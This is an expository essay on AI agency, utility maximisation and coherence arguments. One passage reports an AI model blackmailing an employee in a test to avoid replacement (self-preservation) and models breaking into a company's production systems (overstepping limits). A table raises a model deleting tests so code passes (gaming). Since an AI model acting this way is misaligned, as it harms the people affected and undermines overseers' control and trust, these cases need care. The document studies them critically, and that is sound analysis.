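LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, builds this separation into its account of agency. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three pillars of agency, the same properties that Bengio's earlier paper used: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

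A weighing scale has almost no affordances, since it can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, which is close to Chollet's idea but concerns knowledge rather than skill. In theory, someone could improve a system's intelligence without changing the other two pillars.

Fornasiere and colleagues use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to show where goal-directedness begins. They say that a classifier trained in the usual way has no preference, but that it does have one if its developers artificially give one class double the weight.

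Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a scan shows a tumour, and that 40 per cent of scans with a certain appearance really do. Ordinary training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The average penalty is lowest when its estimate *q* equals the true frequency *p*, so it learns to answer 0.4. If the developers double the penalty on scans that do show tumours, the best estimate becomes

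q = 2p ÷ (2p + 1 − p) = 0.8 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.57.

The classifier now tends to label scans "tumour" even when such scans are more often healthy. Its developers may have good reasons for this, since missing a tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. But its output now mixes an estimate of the facts with a judgement about which mistakes matter more.

It is less clear that the *classifier* has acquired a goal. Doubling the weight on tumours has the same effect as adding a second copy of every tumour scan to the training data. In a hospital where tumours really were that common, the same network's estimates would be unbiased. The preference therefore depends on how the training relates to the evidence, and nobody could find it by inspecting the network alone. LawZero's researchers similarly describe language models as not goal-directed *relative to* the text they learned from.

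The weighted classifier also fails the stricter test of choosing outputs for their expected effects, because it does not predict what a doctor will do with its answer. "Biased" describes it better than "goal-directed", although a bias can affect outcomes just as a goal can. The example is mainly useful as a warning that a single number in the training formula can build the makers' preferences into a predictor.

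### Whether general intelligence must question its goals

Some philosophers think this separation fails at the highest level of intelligence, because a truly general intelligence would examine its own goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue this in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They criticize an argument with two premises, that AI will become superintelligent and that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis). Together, these premises suggest that a superintelligent machine might pursue something worthless or terrible.

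Müller and Cannon reply that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The prediction of superintelligence concerns *general* intelligence, the kind that humans have and a machine might surpass. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds means to a given end. Their example is a very intelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. In the scenario people fear, it thinks far beyond the board and realises, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But a machine that can have that thought should also be able to consider whether killing people is bad, or whether winning at Go matters. If it can't, its intelligence isn't general, and if it can, it might give up its goal because of what it comes to understand.

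Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, answered them the same year in a paper on their distinction. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could think all these thoughts, but argues that it could consider a reason without being moved by it. If a machine whose goal is to win at Go considers adopting a kinder goal, it will judge the proposal by the goal it has now. It will reject the kinder goal because that goal leads to fewer wins.

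Häggström's reply seems right about what a machine *could* do. To rebut it, Müller and Cannon would need to show that anyone who understands a moral reason necessarily has some motivation to act on it, a claim philosophers have disputed for centuries. Their charge of ambiguity is still useful, because anyone who uses both premises should say which kind of intelligence they mean in each.

Neither side shows that a general intelligence must have goals. Müller and Cannon's point is about what a system with goals should be able to do with them. A predictor without goals could still assess the arguments for and against devoting a life to Go, as it would assess arguments about geology, but it would have no goals of its own to revise afterwards.

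Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a computer science student at Oxford, go further in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They discuss two incidents that made many people fear that machines were becoming clever enough to turn against their makers. In one, an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee in a test to prevent its own replacement. In the other, OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Archer and Suhendra think these models were not general enough to notice that their plans had become absurd.

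Archer and Suhendra start with the chess engine, which never has to evaluate whether a game is worth winning because every situation it meets is a legal position. In the real world, people's plans repeatedly fail, and people can treat a failure either as an obstacle or as a sign that the plan made no sense. When they step back and revise the plan, they make it their own and become responsible for it. Archer and Suhendra regard this as part of what it means to pursue a goal in the real world. In their view, language models are "plot extenders", which continue a story from its own momentum and can't experience it as absurd. A system without goals would also fail this standard, because it has no plans to take responsibility for.

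The incidents are weak evidence for this conclusion. They show that the models did not reject a harmful plan, but the models may still have been able to see what was wrong with it. Human blackmailers can usually explain why blackmail is wrong. Archer and Suhendra say that people often follow inherited plans without thinking, but they don't conclude that those people lack general intelligence.

One could check by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether blackmail was a sensible response to the situation. If it answered well, it would seem to have the capacity to criticise the plan, even if it did not use it. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the criticism merely extends another plot, but then it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count as evidence against their reading. They agree that these systems still pose risks, and their reading wouldn't make the incidents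 harmless, because a model that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether it is too intelligent or not intelligent enough.

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas object to fixed goals for a different reason. In *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2017), they argue that definitions like Legg and Hutter's start too late because they assume that an agent, an environment and a goal already exist. They locate intelligence in the process by which an agent comes to distinguish itself from its surroundings and to have problems at all, and a goal fixed in advance restricts that process. A growing child, for example, acquires new wants as well as getting better at satisfying those it had as an infant.

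This account describes something that the scoring schemes miss, but it is hard to test, because any test needs a standard of success, and choosing one brings back the fixed goal. The account also does not imply that the best intelligence has no goals. Weinbaum and Veitas object to goals that cannot change, so a system designed never to form goals would be as far from their ideal as one that could only pursue a single goal.

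### Describing versatility without mentioning goals

A more basic difficulty with reasoning-based definitions is that solving a problem looks like pursuing a goal, namely the solution. If every act of reasoning has a goal in this sense, then a goal-free reasoner is impossible and the two families of definitions are no longer distinct.

A standard of correctness is different from a preference about effects. A pocket calculator that returns 56 for 7 × 8 is correct, whether or not it wanted to be. Versatile reasoning can be defined in the same way, as giving answers that the available evidence supports to questions on a very wide range of subjects, including unfamiliar ones. This definition doesn't refer to the effects of those answers. The tester, not the system, still has to choose the range of questions, as Legg and Hutter had to choose weights for their environments.

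Choosing what to think about is harder to describe this way. Wang's condition of insufficient resources applies to every real machine, so a good reasoner can't follow up every line of thought. Suppose a system must judge whether a bridge will hold and has time for only one of two checks. One check would settle the question in nine cases out of ten, and the other in one out of ten. If the system picks the first check *because* it expects a better answer, it is choosing an action for its outcome, which looks like a small instance of goal pursuit.

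A designer could remove every trace of goal pursuit from a system's reasoning with a fixed routine that always runs the checks in the same order. This would waste a great deal of effort on hard questions, so the system would probably be less intelligent by definitions such as Chollet's, which equate intelligence with efficiency.

LawZero's design still needs something to direct the system's attention. A *generator* does this by proposing hypotheses and arguments and picking out what is relevant, while an *estimator* assigns probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them impartially and controls which ones take effect. The system also has no drive to find things out. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over both and doesn't look for an experiment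 that would decide between them. Most people would find a human scientist who worked this way oddly incurious, but they would probably still consider the scientist intelligent.

It therefore matters how much the system's choices can affect. Picking the better check affects only its next calculation, and that effect ends when the system gives its answer. If the system could also rent more computers or persuade the user to ask an easier question, choosing whatever improved its answers would mean changing the outside world. Versatile reasoning seems to require choices about what to calculate, but none of the definitions from Gottfredson to Hendrycks requires choices about anything else.

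### How the six systems compare

The table shows how the test systems rate on breadth of reasoning, as Gottfredson and Hendrycks understand it, and on Chollet's criterion, efficiency in learning new skills. The last column shows how the verdict differs from the one under Omohundro's definition.

| System | Breadth of reasoning | Learning new skills | Change from the goal-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
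| Thermostat | None | None | Loses even its doubtful claim to be an AI |
| Classical chess engine | None outside chess | None | From an AI within its game to a narrow tool |
| Twitching robot | None | None | No change |
| Pretrained language model | Wide | Poor, judging by ARC-AGI-1 | From doubtful to a serious candidate |
| Scientist AI predictor | Very wide, if it works as intended | Untested | From not an AI to potentially a very intelligent one |
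| Tool-using language model | Wide | Very good, judging by the best ARC-AGI-3 scores | Little change |

By the standard of versatile reasoning, the Scientist AI predictor ranks above the chess engine because it could reason about almost anything, while the engine can reason about only one game. The order reverses if the standard is having goals, since the engine prefers winning to losing and the predictor is meant to have no preferences. Either could reasonably be called an AI, depending on the definition.

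Reasoning-based definitions of intelligence disagree about pretrained language models. A pretrained model knows a great deal, so it earns many of Hendrycks's points. But it stops learning when its training ends, apart from what it can pick up within a single prompt, so it does badly by both Wang's and Chollet's standards. The best scores on new puzzles come from models that reason at length, which developers usually train them to do by rewarding correct answers. This may mean that strong reasoning is easier to get from a system that is also trained to succeed at tasks, but it doesn't show that the reasoning depends on having a goal.

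Unlike Legg and Hutter's score, these definitions distinguish Shah's twitching robot with an accurate model of the future from an ordinary twitching robot, because the first contains knowledge that the second lacks. Whether the first robot is intelligent depends on whether unused knowledge counts. LawZero's definition requires both acquiring knowledge and using it, which suggests that unused knowledge does not count. Someone would have to connect the robot's model to a screen to find out what it knew, because the robot would only twitch in response to questions.

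## Checking whether a utility function says anything about a system

Writers on AI risk often describe advanced systems as expected utility maximisers, which suggests that those systems have goals. The description is informative only if some behaviour could show it to be false. With some kinds of utility function, none could, because every possible system is a maximiser, even a robot that only twitches. Whether any behaviour could do so depends mostly on what the function assigns utilities to.

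### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The usual reason for thinking about agents in terms of utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, published in the 1940s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, states it for a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. L ≿ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ≻ M means that it likes L more. The theorem assumes four axioms:

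- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries: L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
- **Transitivity.** Its preferences do not go in circles: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.
- **Independence.** Mixing both lotteries with the same third one makes no difference: L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1.

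If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome ω a number, such that

L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

The agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and unit size of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

We derive the numbers from the preferences. For the chess player who valued a draw at 0.9, we set a loss at 0 and a win at 1, then find the chance of winning at which the player would be indifferent between a sure draw and a gamble on a win or a loss. If that chance is 90 per cent, the draw gets 0.9. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that an agent that always chooses what it most prefers will then maximise expected utility, because of how we constructed the utilities. The theorem doesn't show that the player has the number 0.9 anywhere in their head,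 or consults it.

Expected utility theory rules out some preferences. Suppose a win is worth 1 to a player and a loss is worth 0. If the player prefers a sure draw to a 60 per cent chance of winning, with a loss otherwise, a draw must be worth more than 0.6. Suppose the same player also prefers a 30 per cent chance of winning to a 50 per cent chance of a draw, again with a loss otherwise. Then 0.3 must exceed half the value of a draw, so a draw must be worth less than 0.6. No utility function fits both preferences, which together violate the independence axiom.

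It may still be possible to fit a utility function to the player's choices by describing the outcomes more finely. The player may really find losing after turning down a safe draw worse than simply losing, in which case the two should count as different outcomes. But each extra distinction makes the theorem rule out less, and if every complete history counts as a separate outcome, any observed course of action is consistent with it.

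### A utility function for the twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives a recipe for a utility function that works for any system whose policy we know:

1. List every history h that the system could face and every action a open to it.
2. Set U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up these numbers over time.
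4. Compare the totals. The system's own policy earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more.

For the twitching robot, suppose the only actions are to twitch and to stay still, and that it runs for two steps.

| First step | Second step | Utility at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Twitch | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Twitch | Stay still | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Stay still | Twitch | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Stay still | Stay still | 0, 0 | 0 |

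The third row earns 1 at the second step because the policy is to twitch after every history, including those this robot never produces. Twitching twice earns 2 whatever the sensors register, and every other course earns less, so the robot maximises *expected* utility under any beliefs about the world. The same method works for a machine that follows a randomly generated list of actions.

Nobody can write the function down without already knowing the policy, so it can't be used to predict what the system will do. Shah points out that most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, but here we only see the system produce one history instead of another. That leaves only transitivity, which anyone can satisfy by ranking the history that happened above the rest.

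The recipe has to change if actions can affect how long the robot runs. Suppose its battery lasts two steps, but charging on the first step would extend this to five. Charging once and then twitching four times earns 4, while twitching from the start earns 2. The robot that only twitches therefore no longer maximises the function, but one that charges first so that it can twitch more does. To restore the original result, the function must give 0 at every step after the robot first departs from the policy.

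Shah cites an earlier version of the idea, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) used to support training agents with a reward function learned from people's feedback. This approach requires that a suitable function exists. One does if at least one possible history counts as behaving well, because we can define a function that rewards only such histories, but the proof doesn't help us find it.

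### Three ways to make the claim informative

One remedy is to define utility over states of the world at a particular time. Suppose the robot's arm is either up or down, each twitch moves it to the other position, and it starts down. Utility depends only on the arm's position after each of two steps. Twitching twice gives u(up) + u(down), twitching once and then staying still gives 2u(up), and never moving gives 2u(down). Constant twitching is at least as good as both alternatives only if the two positions have equal utility. But then every policy is equally good, so the robot can't be said to pursue either position.

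This only works if somebody fixes in advance what counts as a state. If the snapshot includes a counter of past twitches, the utility could be the number on the counter, and twitching would be best again. Shah also notes that utility over snapshots leaves out things people care about. For example, a fair election and a rigged one could put the same person in office. A compromise is to treat two histories as the same outcome unless they differ in a way someone could plausibly care about.

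Another remedy is to require a short description. A water tank's controller might have 20 on-off sensors and a valve it can open or close. Even if it ignores the past, its policy is a table of 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. If the goal "keep the tank about two-thirds full" and a model of the tank together predict nearly all of those entries, they compress the table into a few lines. For the twitching robot, "it twitches" is already the shortest description. A program that simulated the world and then maximised Shah's function would be longer and would predict nothing more.

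One can also look inside the system for an explicitly represented function, like the formula a classical chess engine uses to score positions. Shah expects that a system maximising such a function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple to fit inside it. But an engineer could give the twitching robot a chip that scores twitching as 1 and staying still as 0, and have it take the action with the higher score. The robot would maximise a short, explicit function and still only twitch, because the function scores actions instead of their effects. A system could also behave just as if it weighed probabilities against utilities without having a separate part for either, so failing to find an explicit function doesn't prove that the system has no goals.

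Critics object that Shah's construction uses the wrong type of function. His U takes a history and an action, while coherence arguments concern outcomes that an agent could reach by several routes. The standard example is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with circular preferences poorer. It assumes that the trader cares about what they end up with, since someone who enjoys trading in circles has made no mistake.

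The critics are right that these arguments rely on the premise that the system cares about outcomes. But somebody then has to defend that premise, perhaps by pointing to how developers train AI. Shah claimed only that the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Reading a utility function off behaviour

Even someone who accepts all these restrictions may be unable to tell *which* function a system maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the inverse problem of inferring the reward function from good behaviour, and found that many functions usually fit. A woman who walks to the station every morning may want to catch a train, get some exercise or buy coffee there. She could also be indifferent to everything, since every action is optimal for someone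 who values all results equally.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a function that values all outcomes equally, but it is a rule of thumb for choosing among functions that all fit the behaviour. More varied evidence can narrow the choice. If the woman stays at home when the trains are on strike, she probably wasn't walking for exercise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, for agents that randomise in a particular way. This works if the observer sees the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future.

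Those results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that the observer knows how it falls short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy, mistakes included: p(R) = π. For any policy and *any* reward function, some planner connects the two. At least four explanations fit a strong chess player perfectly:

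- The player wants to win and plans well.
- The player wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose.
- The player wants nothing and would make these moves whatever the reward.
- The player wants only to make the move that they in fact make in each position.

The last explanation is Shah's function with the current position in place of the whole history. All four explanations predict the same move in every position, so we can't distinguish them by watching the moves.

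Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did, and found that Occam's razor doesn't rule out the silly explanations of a player's behavior. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits to a program, so "wants to lose and plans terribly" is about as simple as "wants to win and plans well". The explanation that the player wants nothing is among the simplest of all, because it needs only the policy.

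A realistic account of a human is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot get them from observation alone. People seem to share enough of these assumptions to understand one another.

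A utility function is somewhat easier to check for an AI than for a person, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the policy, while an engineer can also inspect how an AI works. For example, an engineer can open a classical chess engine and check that it searches for the highest score and not the lowest. This is much harder with a large neural network, which has no labelled parts. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also means that a short utility function is informative only alongside a claim about how competently the system pursues it. Saying that a system "maximises" a function implies perfect competence, which no real system has on hard problems.

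The system's beliefs are also unknown. Levine describes a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Someone who saw only the landing might conclude that the drone was trying to cause an accident. Many combinations of goals and world models fit the same behaviour, so an observer cannot infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

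If we know an agent's goal, we may be able to infer its beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent wants to cure patients of two types, and treatment A works only on type A and treatment B only on type B. An experimenter gradually raises the share of type-A patients, and the agent switches from B to A when that share reaches 25 per cent. At that point the agent must expect both treatments to cure equally many patients, so by its estimates, 0.25 × A's success rate equals 0.75 × B's. The agent therefore believes that A is three times as effective on its own type as B is. Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to much larger models of the world.

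### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Utility functions over whole histories can fit any behaviour, but more restricted functions can fail to express a sensible goal. Rewards in reinforcement learning are normally *Markov*, meaning they don't depend on anything before the current step. According to the "reward hypothesis", maximising expected total reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express every goal.

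Suppose a robot patrols two rooms in turn and lights either a red or a blue lamp in each. Its owner wants different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which room gets which. If the rewards for red and blue are r₁ and b₁ in the first room and r₂ and b₂ in the second, the two acceptable plans earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, while the two unacceptable plans earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, and no choice of rewards expresses what the owner wants.

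Abel and colleagues also give the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid, a task with no suitable reward function. They found an efficient method for deciding whether a task has one, and tried it on batches of 200 random tasks in small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had none, so the problem isn't limited to specially built examples. A task can even have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

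These limits depend on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the restriction applies to rewards defined on the *same* states as the task. If the patrol robot's state also recorded the colour of the last lamp, the owner could reward a change of colour. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several scores instead of one also removes the limit for sets of acceptable policies.

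An observer who considers only Markov rewards can therefore misread a system that has a goal. Suppose the patrol robot's goal is to light the two rooms in different colours, and it happens to light red and then blue. The observer concludes that it prefers red in the first room and blue in the second. If the first room's red lamp breaks, this theory predicts blue in both rooms, but the robot would light blue and then red.

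### Agents as active predictors

Levine compares the utility maximiser with another general model of an agent, the *active predictor* from theoretical neuroscience. Its central quantity is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent assigned to what it then observed. Instead of a utility function, it has a goal distribution g, which assigns high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit the world, and it acts to bring the world closer to g.

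The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest score on this formula:

Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ).

Here xₜ is the observation at time t and zₜ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is how surprising the agent expects its observations to be, judged by its goal. The second is how much it expects the observations to reveal about the hidden state.

Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Measured in natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.11 for warmth and 2.30 for cold. The creature expects to be warm 95 per cent of the time with a coat, for an average surprise of 0.22, and 20 per cent of the time without one, for an average of 1.86. If it would learn equally much from either choice, it puts on the coat.

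Minimising expected surprise under a goal distribution g is the same as maximising expected utility with u = log g. One can also convert any bounded utility function over observations into a goal distribution. So the goal distribution is no harder to fit to behaviour than a utility function is. If the observations were complete histories, one could always choose a goal distribution that favoured whatever the system did.

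The models make different predictions because of the information term and because of what each allows as a belief or a goal.

| Situation | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that can't affect any later choice | Pays nothing to learn it | Pays something to learn it |
| Evidence too complicated to process exactly | Updates its beliefs perfectly | Adopts the closest belief it can represent, so it makes systematic errors |
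| A chance to fake a thermometer reading | Refuses if its utility depends on the real temperature | Accepts unless it would lose too much information |

For example, learning which of two equally likely states is the true one is worth log 2, or about 0.69, to the active predictor. It would accept an action that was up to that much worse on the first sum, even if the answer were useless. The utility maximiser values information only for its usefulness, but may plan many steps ahead to get it. The active predictor represents belief more realistically, because real systems have limited computing power. The utility model represents goals more flexibly, because it can rank things that the agent never observes.

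Despite its name, an active predictor has goals, and its goal distribution makes it act. If the agent used its own predictions as the goal and ignored information, it would look for the most predictable place, such as a dark and quiet room. A pretrained language model shares only the perceptual half of this design. Its training reduces its surprise at text that it can't change. The Scientist AI predictor is likewise meant to fit its estimates to the evidence without acting to make them come true.

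### A short test

Anyone who says that a system maximises utility should be able to do the following before watching it in a new situation:

1. Name the outcomes that the function ranks, without referring to the system's own policy.
2. State the function, along with the system's assumed beliefs and competence, more briefly than a list of what the system does.
3. Describe something the system could do that would show the claim to be false.

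If they can't, they have only redescribed the behaviour. If they can, the claim is informative, though it may still be wrong.

| System | Proposed utility function | What would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Highest when the room is at the set temperature | Chilling a cold room | Informative, but false if the wiring changes |
| Classical chess engine | Win 1, draw 0.5, loss 0 | Passing up a win that its search has found | Informative and roughly true within the game |
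| Twitching robot | 1 for whatever its policy does | Nothing | Uninformative |
| Pretrained language model | Highest when later text is easy to predict | Giving full probability to likely words that make later text harder to predict | Informative, but probably false |
| Scientist AI predictor | Highest when its forecasts come true | Refusing to shade a forecast that could fulfil itself | Informative, but false if the system works as intended |
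| Tool-using language model | 1 if the program passes its tests | Repairing the program when deleting the tests would be easier | Informative, and open to experiment |

Levine refutes the thermostat's proposed utility function by imagining that somebody connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. To check the function proposed for the tool-using model, an experimenter would have to give the model a chance to delete the tests, because on most jobs a function that gives 1 only for working software predicts the same behaviour as the proposed one.

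## Deciding whether capable systems will come to maximise utility

Some writers on AI risk predict that any sufficiently capable system will come to maximise expected utility, whatever its makers intended, because a system that does anything else wastes things it values. If they are right, people would have reason to expect this of future systems before testing them.

Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, developed it. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

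1. If an agent does not maximise expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that is certain to leave it with less of something it values.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not fall for such trades.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

This is usually called the coherence argument. Its supporters often add a fourth step, that such an agent will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

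### How a money pump works

Suppose a system prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and a dollar, and it will pay one cent to swap what it has for something it prefers.

| Trade | Fruit or vegetable held | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for banana | Banana | $0.99 |
| Banana for carrot | Carrot | $0.98 |
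| Carrot for apple | Apple | $0.97 |

The system has its apple back and is three cents poorer. After 33 rounds it has one cent left. No utility function fits these preferences, because the banana's utility would have to be higher than the apple's, the carrot's higher than the banana's, and the apple's higher than the carrot's.

Bales points out that one could also describe the system as wanting a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. On that description, it paid a cent and got what it wanted at every step.

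### From maximising utility to having goals

Shah objects to the fourth step. His example of a twitching robot shows that a system can maximise some utility function without pursuing anything, so the first three steps could all be correct without establishing whether a system has goals.

One reply is that Shah considers only a system's behaviour, while the coherence argument concerns its behaviour given its preferences. Suppose travel-booking software holds a fixed ticket. It pays 20 dollars to make the ticket flexible, then accepts a 10-dollar refund to make it fixed again. An observer can always write down a utility function that ranks this sequence first. But if the software really contains separate preferences for money and flexibility, and weighs them differently in each decision, then by its own standards it has lost ten dollars and ended up with the same ticket.

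The software might then detect the loss and correct its own weights, its developers might correct them, or customers might switch to a rival product. The corrected version will probably put one consistent price on flexibility, since that is the smallest change that stops the loss. It is much less likely to come to prefer buying upgrades and returning them. Pressure towards consistency would therefore tend to make the software better at satisfying its existing preferences.

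This reply seems right, and it usefully moves the discussion from what is logically possible to what is likely. But the pressure applies only to systems that have preferences, so neither the twitching robot nor a predictor that prefers nothing has any inconsistency to repair. The pressure can also be weak. People are intelligent enough to notice their own inconsistent preferences, but they mostly still have them.

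Another reply is that training will supply the preferences. Suppose developers grade a trading system on how much money it holds at the end of a simulated day. A version that swaps fruit in circles will score lower than one that keeps its apple, so training will remove it, even if someone could describe the circular trades as exactly what it wanted.

This is a good reason to expect consistency from systems trained in that way. However, it depends on a premise about what developers reward in training, which no theorem provides. If the developers had instead given a point for each swap to the next item in the circle, training would have produced a system that a money pump could exploit repeatedly. If they had graded the accuracy of forecasts, training would not have produced a trader at all. Many developers do grade outcomes, mostly through reinforcement learning, and commercial pressure gives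 them reason to continue. Anyone who relies on this should state it as a premise, because the inference from capability to goals depends mostly on it.

### The theorems assume completeness

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the results that people cite in support of the first premise and found that none of them establishes it.

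| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit some utility function | Any mention of exploitation |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that add up to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
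| Complete class theorem | If no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, the policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments concern exploitation, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent will respond to offers. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published careful versions in 2022. Completeness is the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, and his arguments for the other axioms all assume it, so they don't work if completeness fails.

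Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

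A gap seems to make the owner vulnerable to a money pump. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The owner prefers A to A− but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. The owner starts with A and knows that a dealer will offer B for A, and then A− for B.

| Owner's choices | Final holding | Compared with keeping A |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | A | The same |
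| Accept the first swap, refuse the second | B | Neither better nor worse |
| Accept both swaps | A− | Worse by a dollar |

The egg's owner could accept either swap without going against their preferences, so they might accept both and lose a dollar. But they could also refuse either one without giving up anything they prefer, whereas the fruit trader wanted every swap it made.

Thornley's rule is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. An owner who has given up A will therefore refuse A− and keep the album. The owner loses nothing by refusing, since they did not prefer A− to the album.

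The rule will not force an agent that looks ahead to act against its preferences. It could do so only if it forbade one option at the second step for being worse than A, and the only other option was worse still. Both options would then be worse than A, so the agent would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. An agent without that knowledge may lose out, but Thornley would blame its ignorance, not its preferences.

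### Replies to Thornley

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences would often do better, by its own standards, if it filled them in. They treat such an agent as a committee that changes course only if every member agrees.

Suppose a committee has two members and will soon receive one of two offers, each with a 50 per cent chance. One offer is worth 3 to the first member and costs the second member 1. The other is worth 3 to the second and costs the first 1. If the members decide only when an offer arrives, one of them will veto it, and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect

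0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

Both members therefore want the agreement. Once they make it, the committee acts as if it were maximising the sum of their utilities, and the gap between these options disappears.

This is a stronger challenge than the egg and the album, because the committee misses a gain even if it never accepts a bad trade. But the challenge requires that the members can foresee the offers and bind themselves, and that each already values gambles by their expected utility, which the coherence argument was partly meant to establish. Sami Petersen responded with a formal choice rule meant to let an agent keep its gaps without following a plan that is worse by its own standards. The dispute gives some agents a reason to close some of their gaps, but it has not produced the theorem that the first premise needs.

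Bales says in a footnote that he suspects the money pump for completeness does succeed for his purposes, though he doesn't defend this at length. Thornley asks whether an AI will decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales asks only whether its behaviour will fit that description. The difference may matter here, since an owner who refuses A− because they once held A behaves, on that occasion, just like someone who prefers albums to eggs.

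### Whether immunity to exploitation is worth the cost

Bales himself rejects the first premise because of a different axiom, continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it refuses any risk, however small, of a particular disaster in return for an ordinary benefit. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of the disaster, and also to avoid a chance of 0.01 per cent or one in a trillion. This isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny does reduce the risk, though it may look foolish. Bales adds that a system designed to promote wellbeing might sensibly treat infinite suffering this way.

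He also doubts the second premise, that capable agents will avoid exploitation. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

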